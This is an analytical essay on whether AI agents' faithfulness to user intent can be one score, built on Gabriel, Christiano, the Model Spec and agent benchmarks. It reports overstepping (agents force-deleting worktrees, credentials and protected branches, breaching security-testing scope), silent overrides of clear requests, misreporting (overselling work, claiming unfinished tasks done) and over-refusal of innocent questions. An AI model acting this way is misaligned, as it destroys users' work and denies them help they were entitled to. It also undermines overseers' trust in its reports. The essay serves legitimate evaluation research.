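# Can faithfulness to user intent be summarized as one scalar score?

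## What faithfulness to intent means and what a single score claims

Faithfulness to intent is how well an AI system's behaviour matches what its user meant, including the limits the user took for granted. It became a practical concern when language models went from chatbots to agents, which run commands, edit files and send messages on someone's behalf. Developers want to know whether a new model is more faithful than the previous one, and buyers want to know which model to pay for. Both would like a scalar score, a single number by which anyone can compare any two systems.

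A programmer might tell a coding agent to "clean up the old branches", meaning the separate lines of work that accumulate in a shared code repository. Read literally, the request covers every old branch, though it doesn't say how old. The programmer wants a short list of branches that are all still in use. A two-year-old branch that a colleague updated yesterday should therefore stay, while one from last week can go if its work is already in the main code. The programmer also expects the agent to respect some unstated limits. It shouldn't destroy work that exists nowhere else or touch the release branches, and if in doubt it should show the list before deleting anything. An agent can follow the literal request without producing the result the programmer wants, or produce that result but break one of the limits.

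An agent that breaks limits can do lasting damage. In *the day my ai agent deleted 29 git worktrees*, a post on the blog of the software company Mergify, a programmer describes an agent that force-deleted working copies of a repository while they still contained unsaved work. Git, the tool that tracks the changes, blocks such a deletion unless the command includes an explicit override. The programmer points out that a human developer would have shown the list first, a step so obvious that nobody thinks to ask for it. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test coding agents on tasks that include deleting stale branches. They call a request underspecified when it leaves the operation, the object or the scope unstated. They observe that an agent that force-deletes a protected branch has "done the task" if evaluators score only task completion.

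### Which of the user's wishes counts

"What the user meant" can refer to several things. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six possible targets for AI alignment. The simplest is instructions, where the system does what the person tells it to do. Gabriel illustrates the risk with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for, and a boat-racing program that circled forever collecting points because its designers had trained it to maximise its score when they wanted it to finish the race. Few researchers want such literal obedience, so the usual target is expressed intentions, where the system does what the person intends. This requires the system to understand culture and institutions as well as grammar. Even then, intentions don't cover every case, because they are partial plans. The programmer may never have thought about the half-finished experiment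 on a forgotten branch, in which case there is no intention about it to be faithful to. Intentions can also be misinformed or harmful, which is one reason Gabriel considers other targets.

An agent can fill the gaps by consulting revealed preferences, meaning what the person's past behaviour shows them to prefer. If the programmer has always deleted anything untouched for ninety days, the agent could do the same. But the inference is unreliable because many different sets of goals would produce the same behaviour, and past behaviour provides the least evidence about rare situations such as emergencies. People also choose things that are bad for them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which takes up Gabriel's list, describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough.

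Informed preferences are what the person would want if they were rational and knew the facts. They correct for ignorance, but someone has to work out what the better-informed person would want, and records of behaviour can't settle that. Gabriel's remaining targets are further from the user's wishes. Interests are what is objectively good for the person, and values are what the system morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that this account of values is too vague to put into practice. It proposes defining values as the criteria people use when choosing, excluding those that are merely means to something else. An evaluator could at least ask people about these criteria.

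An evaluator has to choose a target before scoring the agent, because the same act can score differently under different targets. Suppose the agent keeps one old branch because the programmer will probably miss it some day. That is a failure if the target is the programmer's instructions, but it may be a success if the target is their informed preferences. If the target is their expressed intentions, the result depends on whether they had that branch in mind.

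OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) announced the 29 October 2026 version, which puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values. The others are harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling faithfulness "the foundation" of its approach.

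*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the wording most useful to anyone designing a score. In that passage, OpenAI faults both a model that follows instructions only literally and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may raise a consideration, such as that the user might regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat its forecast of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has already made. In Gabriel's vocabulary, the model should act on expressed intentions and use informed preferences only as a reason to speak up. In the branches example, it should tell the programmer that three of the branches hold work that exists nowhere else and ask whether to delete those too.

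AlShikh (2026) measured private deciding in *I Know Better Than You* by giving 15 models the same 145 clear and lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms or writing an HR policy, and counting how often each model weakened or altered what the user had ordered without flagging the change. Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 42.8% of the prompts and Claude Fable 5.2 on 29.7%, while the other 13 models averaged 5.8%. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. A perfectly literal model would get a perfect result on this test, since every order was clear and only silent departures counted as faults. The same model would do badly on a test made of vague requests, like the one about the branches. Following requests more literally can therefore reduce one of the two failures that OpenAI describes while increasing the other, so whoever builds a single score has to decide how many silent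 overrides are as bad as one act of blind literalism.

Faithfulness also depends on whose intent counts. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that every instruction has a level of authority and that the model should prioritize the letter and spirit of the higher one. An agent that refuses a user's request because the product's developer has prohibited it is being faithful to the developer rather than the user. Unstated limits can also change. In October OpenAI moved its rule about controlling side effects down to the level that users can explicitly override, a change that Mowshowitz regrets. A programmer who writes "delete the lot, I have backups" has lifted a limit, and an agent that keeps hesitating is now less faithful, even though hesitating was right before that message. OpenAI's March post charts its models' compliance with the Spec section by section,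 which is a sensible way to report on a document that makes so many separate demands.

### Trying and doing

Alignment researchers often use a definition that covers a system's motives but not its knowledge or ability. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. Christiano used the more specific name "intent alignment" in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples because it thinks the operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned despite this mistake, and learning more about the operator would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

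No test measures what an agent is trying to do. Ji and colleagues score an agent by comparing the state of the system before and after it acts, which is about as rigorous as behavioural scoring gets, but the comparison shows only what changed. Suppose the agent deleted a release branch. It may have misread a date, or it may have had every relevant fact and deleted the branch because a shorter list looked more like a finished job. The repository ends up in the same state either way. On Christiano's definition, misreading the date is an honest mistake by an aligned system, while the other case is a failure of alignment. A behavioural score therefore mixes motive with competence, and a model can rise in the ranking by becoming more capable, without any change in what it is trying to do. A system indifferent to its operator could also rise if it had learned what evaluators check.

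Asking the model why it acted provides limited evidence of its motive. AlShikh challenged Claude over 65 of its silent overrides, across four turns of conversation, and in 75.4% of those cases Claude acknowledged that it had substituted its own judgement. But it did so under pressure, and a model that has learned to agree with an annoyed user would say the same thing whatever the real cause of the edit.

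Christiano conceded much of this at the outset. He called his definition "extremely imprecise" because it is unclear how to apply a word like "motive" to an AI system, and he thought "what H wants", where H is the operator, was even more problematic. He also described deciding when to ask, a skill that is hard to classify as either motive or competence. An aligned system would weigh how much the choice matters to the operator, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be, and it could still get that calculation wrong. An agent that deletes without asking may have no regard for the programmer's wishes, or it may only misjudge when programmers welcome questions.

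Arguments about whether today's models are aligned have the same problem. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* disagrees with the many people, especially AI company employees, who think current systems are genuinely trying to do what they are supposed to do. Its evidence is that models oversell their work, leave out problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. It sensibly puts "try" in quotation marks and adds that this behaviour occurs mostly on larger and harder tasks. Those are also the tasks where a lack of skill would show.

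Faithfulness in the behavioural sense concerns what the system did, so an evaluator can score it without determining the system's motives. For the same reason, a high score does not prove intent alignment.

### What kind of property the score measures

An evaluator can see which branches an agent deleted and which it kept, but cannot directly see whether that behaviour was faithful. Like honesty and intelligence, faithfulness is a construct, a property that people infer from measurements because they cannot observe it. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its makers say it measures. A test of faithfulness that mostly rewarded knowledge of git would have low construct validity, however precise its results.

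Many benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, either don't define what they measure or give no evidence that they measure it. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About a fifth offered no definition of what they measured. Of those that did, 47.8% used a definition that other researchers contest, as alignment benchmarks often did. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity. These percentages are approximate because reviewers sometimes coded the same article differently. On a sample of 46 articles that two reviewers coded, agreement after correcting for chance was about 0.52, where 1 would be perfect.

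Validity also depends on whether a construct causes its measurements or is made up of them. Temperature is a reflective construct, meaning that it causes its measurements. Several thermometers in one room rise and fall together because they all respond to the room's temperature. Removing one loses a little precision, but the rest still measure the same thing, and warming one by hand doesn't change the room's temperature. Socio-economic status is a formative construct, meaning that it is made up of components such as income and education, so a rise in income is itself a rise in status. These components need not move together, since a doctoral student may have plenty of education and very little income, and an index that drops education no longer measures the same construct.

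Factor analysis, the usual statistical check for a single dimension, tests whether one underlying quantity could account for the variation that a set of measurements share. This is a fair test of a reflective construct, because a common cause ought to produce shared variation. A formative construct doesn't predict that its parts will be correlated. If the various tests of faithfulness turned out to be unrelated, that would seriously undermine the idea of a single underlying faithfulness, but not a formative index built from the same tests. The makers of that index would have to justify the weight they gave each part on other grounds, even if factor analysis did find a single dimension.

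Which sort of construct faithfulness is depends on the definition. Christiano's definition suggests a reflective construct, because if a system is trying to do what its user wants, that disposition should show up across all the tests, although differences in skill would also affect the results. The behavioural definition leans towards a formative construct, because picking the right branches and staying within the programmer's limits are parts of faithfulness to the request rather than effects of it. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of benchmarks treat their subject as a composite and 36.5% as a single whole, though a composite can still have a common cause behind it. For composites, they recommend measuring the parts separately, but they allow combined measures where no single measure is adequate.

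### Three claims behind one number

Someone who publishes a single faithfulness score may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for the others.

The most scientifically ambitious claim behind a single score is that one dimension explains the differences between models. If that is true, then once you know a model's position on that dimension, knowing its result on one test of faithfulness does little more to help you predict its results on the others. Factor analysis is directly relevant to this claim because it concerns how models vary.

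The claim that one ranking of models suits every user and purpose is separate, and it doesn't follow from the existence of a single dimension. Suppose models differed only in how readily they go ahead without asking. Every test would line up along that dimension, but a programmer working in a throwaway copy of the repository would want the readiest model, while the person responsible for the live system would want the most hesitant. They would rank the models in opposite orders. Conversely, if one model beat all the others at every part of faithfulness, everyone would agree on the winner even if the parts were unrelated. More often, each model is better at some parts and worse at others. Suppose one agent picks the right branches 90% of the time and respects the limits 60% of the time, while another manages 70% and 80%. With equal weights they tie at 75%, but anyone who cares more about limits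 will prefer the second agent, and further testing won't show that preference to be mistaken.

The most modest claim is that one number is good enough for a particular decision. The number only has to track what matters to the person deciding closely enough for the stakes, so this claim doesn't require faithfulness to have a single dimension or a universal ordering. A firm that wants its contracts to contain the terms its negotiators agreed could reasonably choose a model by AlShikh's override rate and ignore other aspects of faithfulness, but it would need the rate for legal prompts. The 13 models that averaged 5.8% across all business areas averaged 19.9% on legal prompts, where the two Claude models reached 70.8%. A firm using the overall rate would choose from the right group of models but expect less than a third of the overrides it would get.

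## The separate ways an agent can depart from what the user meant

An agent cleaning up old branches can delete the wrong branch, delete the right one in a needlessly destructive way, or stop without deleting anything. A single faithfulness score has to combine all of these failures. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 count them separately, so we can check how well one kind of failure predicts another.

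### Wrong targets, excessive actions and stopping short

The most detailed breakdown comes from UnderSpecBench, which Ji and colleagues released in July 2026. It covers 69 families of DevOps tasks (the routine work of building, releasing and running software), such as deleting stale branches, rolling back a release and silencing an alert. Each family has one fully explicit instruction and 31 variants made by swapping phrases in it, for a total of 2,208 prompts.

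The 32 wordings vary in three ways. Intent clarity, with four levels, is how plainly the user states the action. Target certainty, also with four levels, is how precisely the user identifies the object, from a full name down to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several candidates. Blast radius, with two levels, is how far a mistake would spread, depending on whether the wording places the operation in a contained development area or on a shared or production system. The files, tools and correct action are the same for every wording.

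A program then checks what changed against a list of what the agent should have changed and a list of what it should have left alone. This gives four rates:

- safe success, the share of runs in which the agent took the intended action on the intended object and did nothing more
- wrong target, the share in which it acted on any other object
- over-scope, the share in which it went beyond the minimum the task required, for instance by using a broader or more destructive command
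- overstep, the share with a wrong target, excess scope or both

An agent that deletes the right branch with an over-broad command has overstepped, so the run doesn't count as a safe success.

If the agent changed nothing, the state of the system is the same whether it asked a sensible question or silently failed. For these runs, a language model read the agent's last message and classified it as an answerable question, an outright refusal, or a deferral, where the agent stopped after an analysis, a plan or a dry run. A person who labelled 100 of these messages blind agreed with the model on 85.

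Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model's commands and returns the results to it. They turned off all permission requests, so only the agent's own judgement could prevent an instruction from leading to damage. The figures are percentages of all runs.

| Harness and model | Safe success | Overstep | Wrong target | Over-scope | Ask | Defer | Refuse |
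|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode + Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 15.8 | 26.0 | 38.3 | 10.4 | 2.2 |
| OpenCode + Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 32.2 | 20.3 | 31.0 | 10.5 | 25.7 | 2.5 |
| OpenCode + DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 31.8 | 44.4 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Code + Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 13.1 | 24.9 | 44.5 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Codex + Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 31.4 | 31.8 | 18.6 | 0.2 |

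OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 has the highest rate of safe success, at 36.8%, and also the highest rate of overstepping, at 46.3%. It acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked, so it had more chances both to be right and to do damage. Which configuration is best depends on how many safe successes it takes to outweigh one overstep.

Once an agent acted, the choice of configuration made little difference to how often it overstepped. In four of the five configurations, between 56% and 58% of the runs with an action were oversteps, and in the fifth, Codex with Codex-5.1-mini, 68% were. The paper's abstract gives the range of 55.8% to 67.8% as a share of runs, but it is a share of the runs in which the agent acted. Over all runs, overstepping ranges from 27.0% to 46.3%. Most of the variation in the table therefore comes from how readily each configuration acts. This readiness is close to a single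 dimension, but neither end of it represents faithfulness, because the right amount of action depends on what the agent could damage.

An agent's behavior depends on its harness as well as its model. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs inside Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and in 10.5% inside OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier, and they advise users to choose a harness with a built-in way to ask. That advice calls for some caution, because the model's overstepping rate was about 32% in both harnesses. It also had fewer safe successes in Codex than in OpenCode (15.5% against 25.3%) and fewer deferrals.

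Vague targets reduced safe success the most. Across all five configurations, safe success among runs where the agent acted fell from 67.9% when the instruction named a unique object to 8.6% when the target was vaguest. Agents still acted in 59.5% of runs at the vaguest level, down from 70.9%. Vague intent had a smaller effect, lowering safe success among runs with an action from 50.9% to 29.4%. Blast radius made little difference, as agents acted in 65.5% of runs at the lower level and 64.0% at the higher one, and their actions were about equally good. This is perhaps partly because only the wording changed, so an agent that inspected the system would have found no additional danger.

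Agents asked the user questions steadily more often as the target became vaguer, but not as the intent became vaguer. For Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, the rate of asking climbed from 30.2% at the clearest level of intent to 63.1% at the third level, then dropped to 49.6% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues explain that a missing target gives the agent something definite to ask about, such as which branch the user means, whereas a vague purpose doesn't.

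Over-scope also differed by kind of task, at 14.4% on work such as managing issues and 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring, where changing a shared control affects much more than the object the user named. A benchmark's overall rate therefore depends on its mix of tasks. It also depends on how its designers interpreted each request, since every task has exactly one correct action and people can disagree about what a request meant.

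### Limits the user states and limits the user assumes

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that finish the job but also do something the user never authorised. It defines an action as overeager if the request does not explicitly or implicitly allow it and the action either changes something or reads sensitive data such as private keys. In one scenario, the user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five. A test of task completion would have passed this run because the rubbish was gone.

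Users rarely list what is off limits, but benchmark designers are tempted to, because explicit limits make violations easier to score. Qu and colleagues tested the effect by running 76 scenarios in Claude Code with and without a statement of the scope of the user's consent, keeping everything else identical. Removing the statement raised the share of runs with an overeager action from 0.0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7 and from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6. Respecting a stated limit and inferring an unstated one are evidently different skills, and a test that states the limits measures only the easier one.

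The size of the effect is uncertain. Qu and colleagues picked the 76 scenarios by hand, and when they used a different random seed to rerun the MiniMax condition that lacked the statement, the rate was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. Their full benchmark has 500 scenarios and also varies the style of the prompt, the files and the traps. On that benchmark, the gap between prompts with no stated scope and prompts with explicit limits shrank to 2.6 points for GLM-4.6, too small to distinguish from chance.

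The harness had a much clearer effect. In the full benchmark, Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, 10.4% in Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex CLI and 1.1% in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. Average task completion was between 70% and 75% in all four harnesses. The ranking of the models also changed with the harness. Of the three models that ran in every harness, Sonnet 4.6 was by far the most overeager in Claude Code but narrowly the least overeager in Codex CLI. A score for the model alone would mislead users of both harnesses. The absolute rates may be a little high, because in a sample of 50 runs, human annotators confirmed only 19 of the 25 that the automatic scoring flagged.

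Agents don't reliably obey stated limits either. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 30 security-testing tasks that they could complete only by going outside the client's stated limits. It also ran each task without the limits to measure capability. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 81.1% of the unrestricted runs and stayed within the limits in 70.0% of the restricted ones. Sonnet 4.6 was not far behind in capability, at 71.1%, but stayed within the limits in only 34.4% of restricted runs.

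Trinity Large Thinking stayed within the limits most often, at 86.7%. But it completed only 12.2% of the unrestricted runs, so it may have looked obedient largely because it rarely got far enough to reach a limit. Restraint is hard to interpret without a separate measure of capability. All these violation rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work, where there is usually a permitted way to finish.

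### Satisfying the wording without doing the job

Users often attach conditions to a request, such as a word limit or a required keyword, and standard tests of instruction following check whether the output meets them. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that such conditions can make a model fail at the task itself. They began with maths, question-answering and coding problems that a model had already solved. From each correct answer they extracted five features, including its length, method and structure, and added these to the prompt as requirements. The original answer already met these requirements, so a robust model should solve the problem again. SustainScore is the percentage of these problems that the model still solves.

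GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 perform almost identically on the standard tests, scoring 90.9% and 92.5% for instruction following and both solving 77.1% of the coding problems. But when requirements were added, GPT-4.1 mini solved only 50.8% of the coding problems it had solved before, while DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 90.1%. In a separate maths test, eight models had to include between one and 16 keywords in their answers to problems they had already solved. On average they included over 94% of the keywords but solved only 84% of the problems. Checking only for keywords would have missed most of these failures.

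Some of the drop is unrelated to the requirements. When Qi and colleagues paraphrased the maths problems at greater length without adding requirements, six models failed on 2% to 7% of the problems they had previously solved. The researchers call this negligible, but it is on average about half of the same models' loss when requirements were added. The losses in coding are often much larger, and the researchers ran the paraphrase check only on maths. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the drop in current models is unknown.

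A user may also leave out a requirement because they don't know it exists. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to retry payments that time out. The logs show that most of these payments went through and only the confirmation got lost, so retrying them would charge customers twice. The user hasn't thought of this but would certainly object to it. A faithful agent has to consider what the user would want if they had read the logs, which Gabriel calls an informed preference.

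Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks with five requirements each, all discoverable from the files, the records or test runs. They gave models either the full specification or the partial instruction that an under-informed user would write, which covered at most two of the five requirements. The success rates of the eight strongest models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction. The ranking also changed, with GLM-5.3-Flash beating Kimi-K3 on full specifications (78.1% to 75.0%) but losing to it on partial ones (10.9% to 21.9%). The researchers also examined 100 real coding sessions and found that 56 began with an instruction that left out something necessary.

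This benchmark rewards agents for dealing with things the user never mentioned, while the overeagerness benchmark penalises them for touching such things. An agent can in principle do well on both, because preventing a double charge serves the request and deleting someone's credentials doesn't. But a developer who trained a model simply to show more initiative might well improve its score on the first benchmark and worsen its score on the second.

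### Asking, and making use of the answer

An agent can close many of these gaps by asking the user good questions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides this skill into noticing that something is missing, asking a question that targets it, and using the answer. In its experiments on vague coding tasks, interaction improved performance by up to 74% compared with no interaction.

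Counting an agent's questions isn't enough, because it can ask pointless ones. *ClarEval* (2026) therefore penalises redundant questions, and *CLEAT* (2026) reports that methods that ask questions at similar rates can differ substantially in how well they judge when one is needed.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, measure both missed and wasted questions. They took 300 coding and database tasks and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five essential pieces of information in each. The agent discovers most of these gaps only after starting work. It can put questions to a simulated human, who gives a useful answer only if the question concerns a real gap. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that concern a real gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that it resolves by asking. Ask-F1 combines them as a harmonic mean:

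Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

Four leading models of early 2026 solved between 86.0% and 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when they had all the information. When they had to find the gaps and ask, success ranged from 5.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex to 39.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. These two models had nearly the same precision, 55.3% and 54.3%, but GPT-5.3-Codex resolved only 14.0% of the gaps, while Opus 4.6 resolved 61.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved almost as many gaps as Opus 4.6 but wasted more questions, with a precision of 35.6%. Skill at asking also didn't carry over reliably from one kind of work to another. Opus 4.6 had the highest Ask-F1 of the four on database tasks, at 57.5%,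 but the lowest on software engineering, at 29.9%.

Users can also volunteer an explanation after a bad first answer. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan et al., 2026) tested 14 models on 398 questions that look harmful but have an innocent purpose. In one, someone taking a marketing course asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media. Each question had a checklist of information that would serve the innocent purpose, and the study measured how much of it the models provided. First answers covered 10.5% to 37.6% of the checklist. When the question included its purpose, coverage was about 25% to 72%, so the models had much of the information and withheld it because they misread the user. When the purpose emerged over several turns of conversation, total coverage reached 37.0% to 75.2%.

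A model's first answer was a poor guide to how well it would adapt. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest initial coverage, 10.5%, but reached 52.5% after clarification and overtook four other models. Some of the gains came from longer conversations, since coverage also rose by 5 to 20 points when the simulated user explained nothing. But the user's replies also made a difference, as models provided more useful information than in their average turn when the user gave a reason and less when the user merely objected.

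As models became more helpful, safety also declined far more in some than in others. With clarification, the share of conversations containing a harmful answer rose by 4.3 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 55.6 for Qwen3-Next-80B. Qwen3-Next-80B also had the highest total coverage after clarification, so a score based on coverage alone would rank it first.

### Whether one lack of competence explains them all

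A sceptic could say that all these failures come from a lack of competence. A more competent agent would notice that a phrase fits three branches, check which of them are in use, recognise when a question is worth asking and understand why a credentials file matters. If the sceptic is right, the separate scores measure one shortfall in different places, and it should shrink everywhere as models improve. Some evidence supports this. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs and traced 72 to the agent's mishandling of evidence about what the task required, which is a failure of competence on most definitions. In the comparison by Caldwell and colleagues, Opus 4.8 was ahead of Sonnet 4.6 in both capability and restraint.

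But a lack of competence can't easily explain why one model behaves so differently in different harnesses. Sonnet 4.6 has the same knowledge in OpenHands as in Claude Code, and agents complete about as many tasks in either, yet Qu and colleagues found it overeager 25 times as often in Claude Code. More capable models don't necessarily ask more questions either. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models follow a person's instructions about where to place pieces. GPT-5 asked for clarification in 23.8% of text turns and the newer GPT-5.5 in 8.8%. GPT-5.5 may have had less need to ask, so its lower rate doesn't prove worse judgement, but ranking the two models' competence by how often they ask would wrongly put GPT-5 first.

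Models also fail to act on what they can recognise. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but in ordinary use almost always answer it without seeking clarification. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5, a much stronger model, still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. The company's analysis of the model's internal workings indicates that it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive, in which case better understanding would not have prevented them.

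The sceptic can respond by widening "competence" to include judgement about when to ask and when to stop. Trinh and colleagues provide some support for this. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding good questions, after which it asked better ones and completed more tasks, and the gains transferred between database work and software engineering. So asking well is a skill in the ordinary sense, but models that are equally good at the task itself can differ greatly in it. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 both solved 86.0% of the fully specified database tasks, but only 5.3% and 17.3%, respectively, when they had to ask. A test of task-solving is therefore a poor substitute for a test of asking, whether or not both count as competence.

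These comparisons each cover only two to 14 models. Even where one model is better than another at one skill and worse at a second, the two skills can still tend to improve together across a larger, more varied set of models.

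## Whether people agree on what the user wanted

Any test of faithfulness depends on someone's view of what the user wanted. If other people would read a request differently from the benchmark's designers, an agent's score partly reflects how well its interpretation matches the designers'. Researchers usually check for this by having several annotators judge the same cases and measuring how often they agree. High agreement is reassuring but doesn't prove that the annotators are right about the user, and careful annotators can still disagree.

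### Correcting agreement for chance

Two people who label cases at random will still agree on some of them, so a raw percentage overstates how much their judgements have in common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did.

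Suppose two annotators judge whether an agent was faithful in 100 cases, and they agree on 90. If each answers "faithful" half the time, the agreement expected by chance (p_e) is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80, which indicates strong agreement. If each answers "faithful" 95 times and they still agree on 90 cases, p_e rises to 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, which is slightly worse than chance.

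In the second sample each annotator reported five failures, and they had none in common. The annotators may have no shared idea of what a failure is, or the sample may have contained hardly any failures to find. Annotators who each make a random mistake in about one case in 20 would agree on about 90% of cases in any sample, but their kappa would be about 0.80 if half the cases were real failures and about 0 if none were. A low kappa can therefore result from confusion or from a lopsided sample, and nobody can tell which without the counts behind it. Serious violations are rare in ordinary use, so a random sample of an agent's work will usually be lopsided. To find out whether annotators can recognise violations, an evaluator should give them a sample that contains many.

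Fleiss' kappa extends chance-corrected agreement to three or more annotators. Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead, as α = 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. It also works when some labels are missing, and it can count ratings that are close together as a smaller disagreement than ratings that are far apart.

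### Mistakes and defensible differences

Companies train models partly on people's choices between pairs of responses. They often collect several choices for each pair and keep only the majority choice, which makes sense if the dissenters made a mistake. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Diverging Preferences* that dissenters usually hadn't made a mistake.

Individual annotations from two datasets previously released only with combined labels show low agreement between annotators. Four annotators compared each of MultiPref's roughly 10,000 pairs of responses, and three to five annotators scored each response in HelpSteer2's roughly 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. Agreement was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises wide disagreements more heavily. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, the annotators disagreed about which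 response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference.

The researchers used 100 of these contested pairs from each dataset to identify ten causes of disagreement, which they grouped into four classes. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one disagreement can have several causes.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The request has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
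| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Whether safety is a reason to refuse | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Whether the model is able to do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
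| Errors | False statements, mistakes or broken output | 14% | 24% |

One request that could be read in two ways was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other displayed a PostgreSQL prompt and waited for a command. An annotator could reasonably prefer either.

Zhang and colleagues attribute over 75% of the disagreements to causes such as length, complexity and vague requests. Assigning these causes takes judgement, and when three of the researchers labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6. Even so, errors would have to be several times more common than they found to justify treating every dissenter as mistaken.

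Only about a fifth of the disagreements concerned what the user was asking for, while most concerned style. Users do care about length and format, but an evaluator shouldn't conclude from the overall rate that people disagree as often about which branches to delete. The annotators also hadn't written the requests. Their choices show that different people would want different responses to the same words, but the person who typed the PostgreSQL request presumably meant one thing by it.

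Later work refines the distinction between error and legitimate difference. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites Zhang and colleagues' finding and points out that major public preference datasets have either a single annotator per example or a single consensus label, so nobody can recover differences between annotators from them. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) makes a similar case about tests of whether one sentence follows from another, and recommends modelling the coexisting interpretations directly instead of trying to resolve them. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates systematic variation, which a model could learn to predict, from random variation.

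*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) separates ambiguity from impossibility, which is the most useful distinction for judging intent. A case is impossible when the material doesn't contain enough information to settle the label. Retraining annotators, the usual remedy for error, won't help, so the evaluator has to add information or drop the case. The paper's taxonomy also includes identity, a problem in which the quality of a label depends on who gave it. Judging another person's intent often involves both impossibility and identity. A transcript of the branch-cleaning session may not show which branches the programmer had in mind, and only the programmer can supply that information.

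### Reading between the lines

People often hint at what they want instead of saying it. *CEI* (2026), a benchmark of indirect speech, has 300 short scenes written by Chun, Sussman and colleagues that contain sarcasm, strained politeness, passive aggression, mixed signals or a change of subject. Three students read each scene and chose the speaker's main emotion from a list of eight. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.21. All three agreed on 14.3% of the scenes, two agreed on 54.3%, and all three gave different answers on 31.3%. Kappa was lowest, at 0.06, when the speaker changed the subject.

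In one scene, a person whose sibling keeps skipping their turn to cook says, "Oh, it's fine, go ahead and go; I can make dinner again". The three students each chose a different emotion: sadness, surprise and joy. Whether the speaker is really giving permission depends on which student is right, and we can't tell from the words alone.

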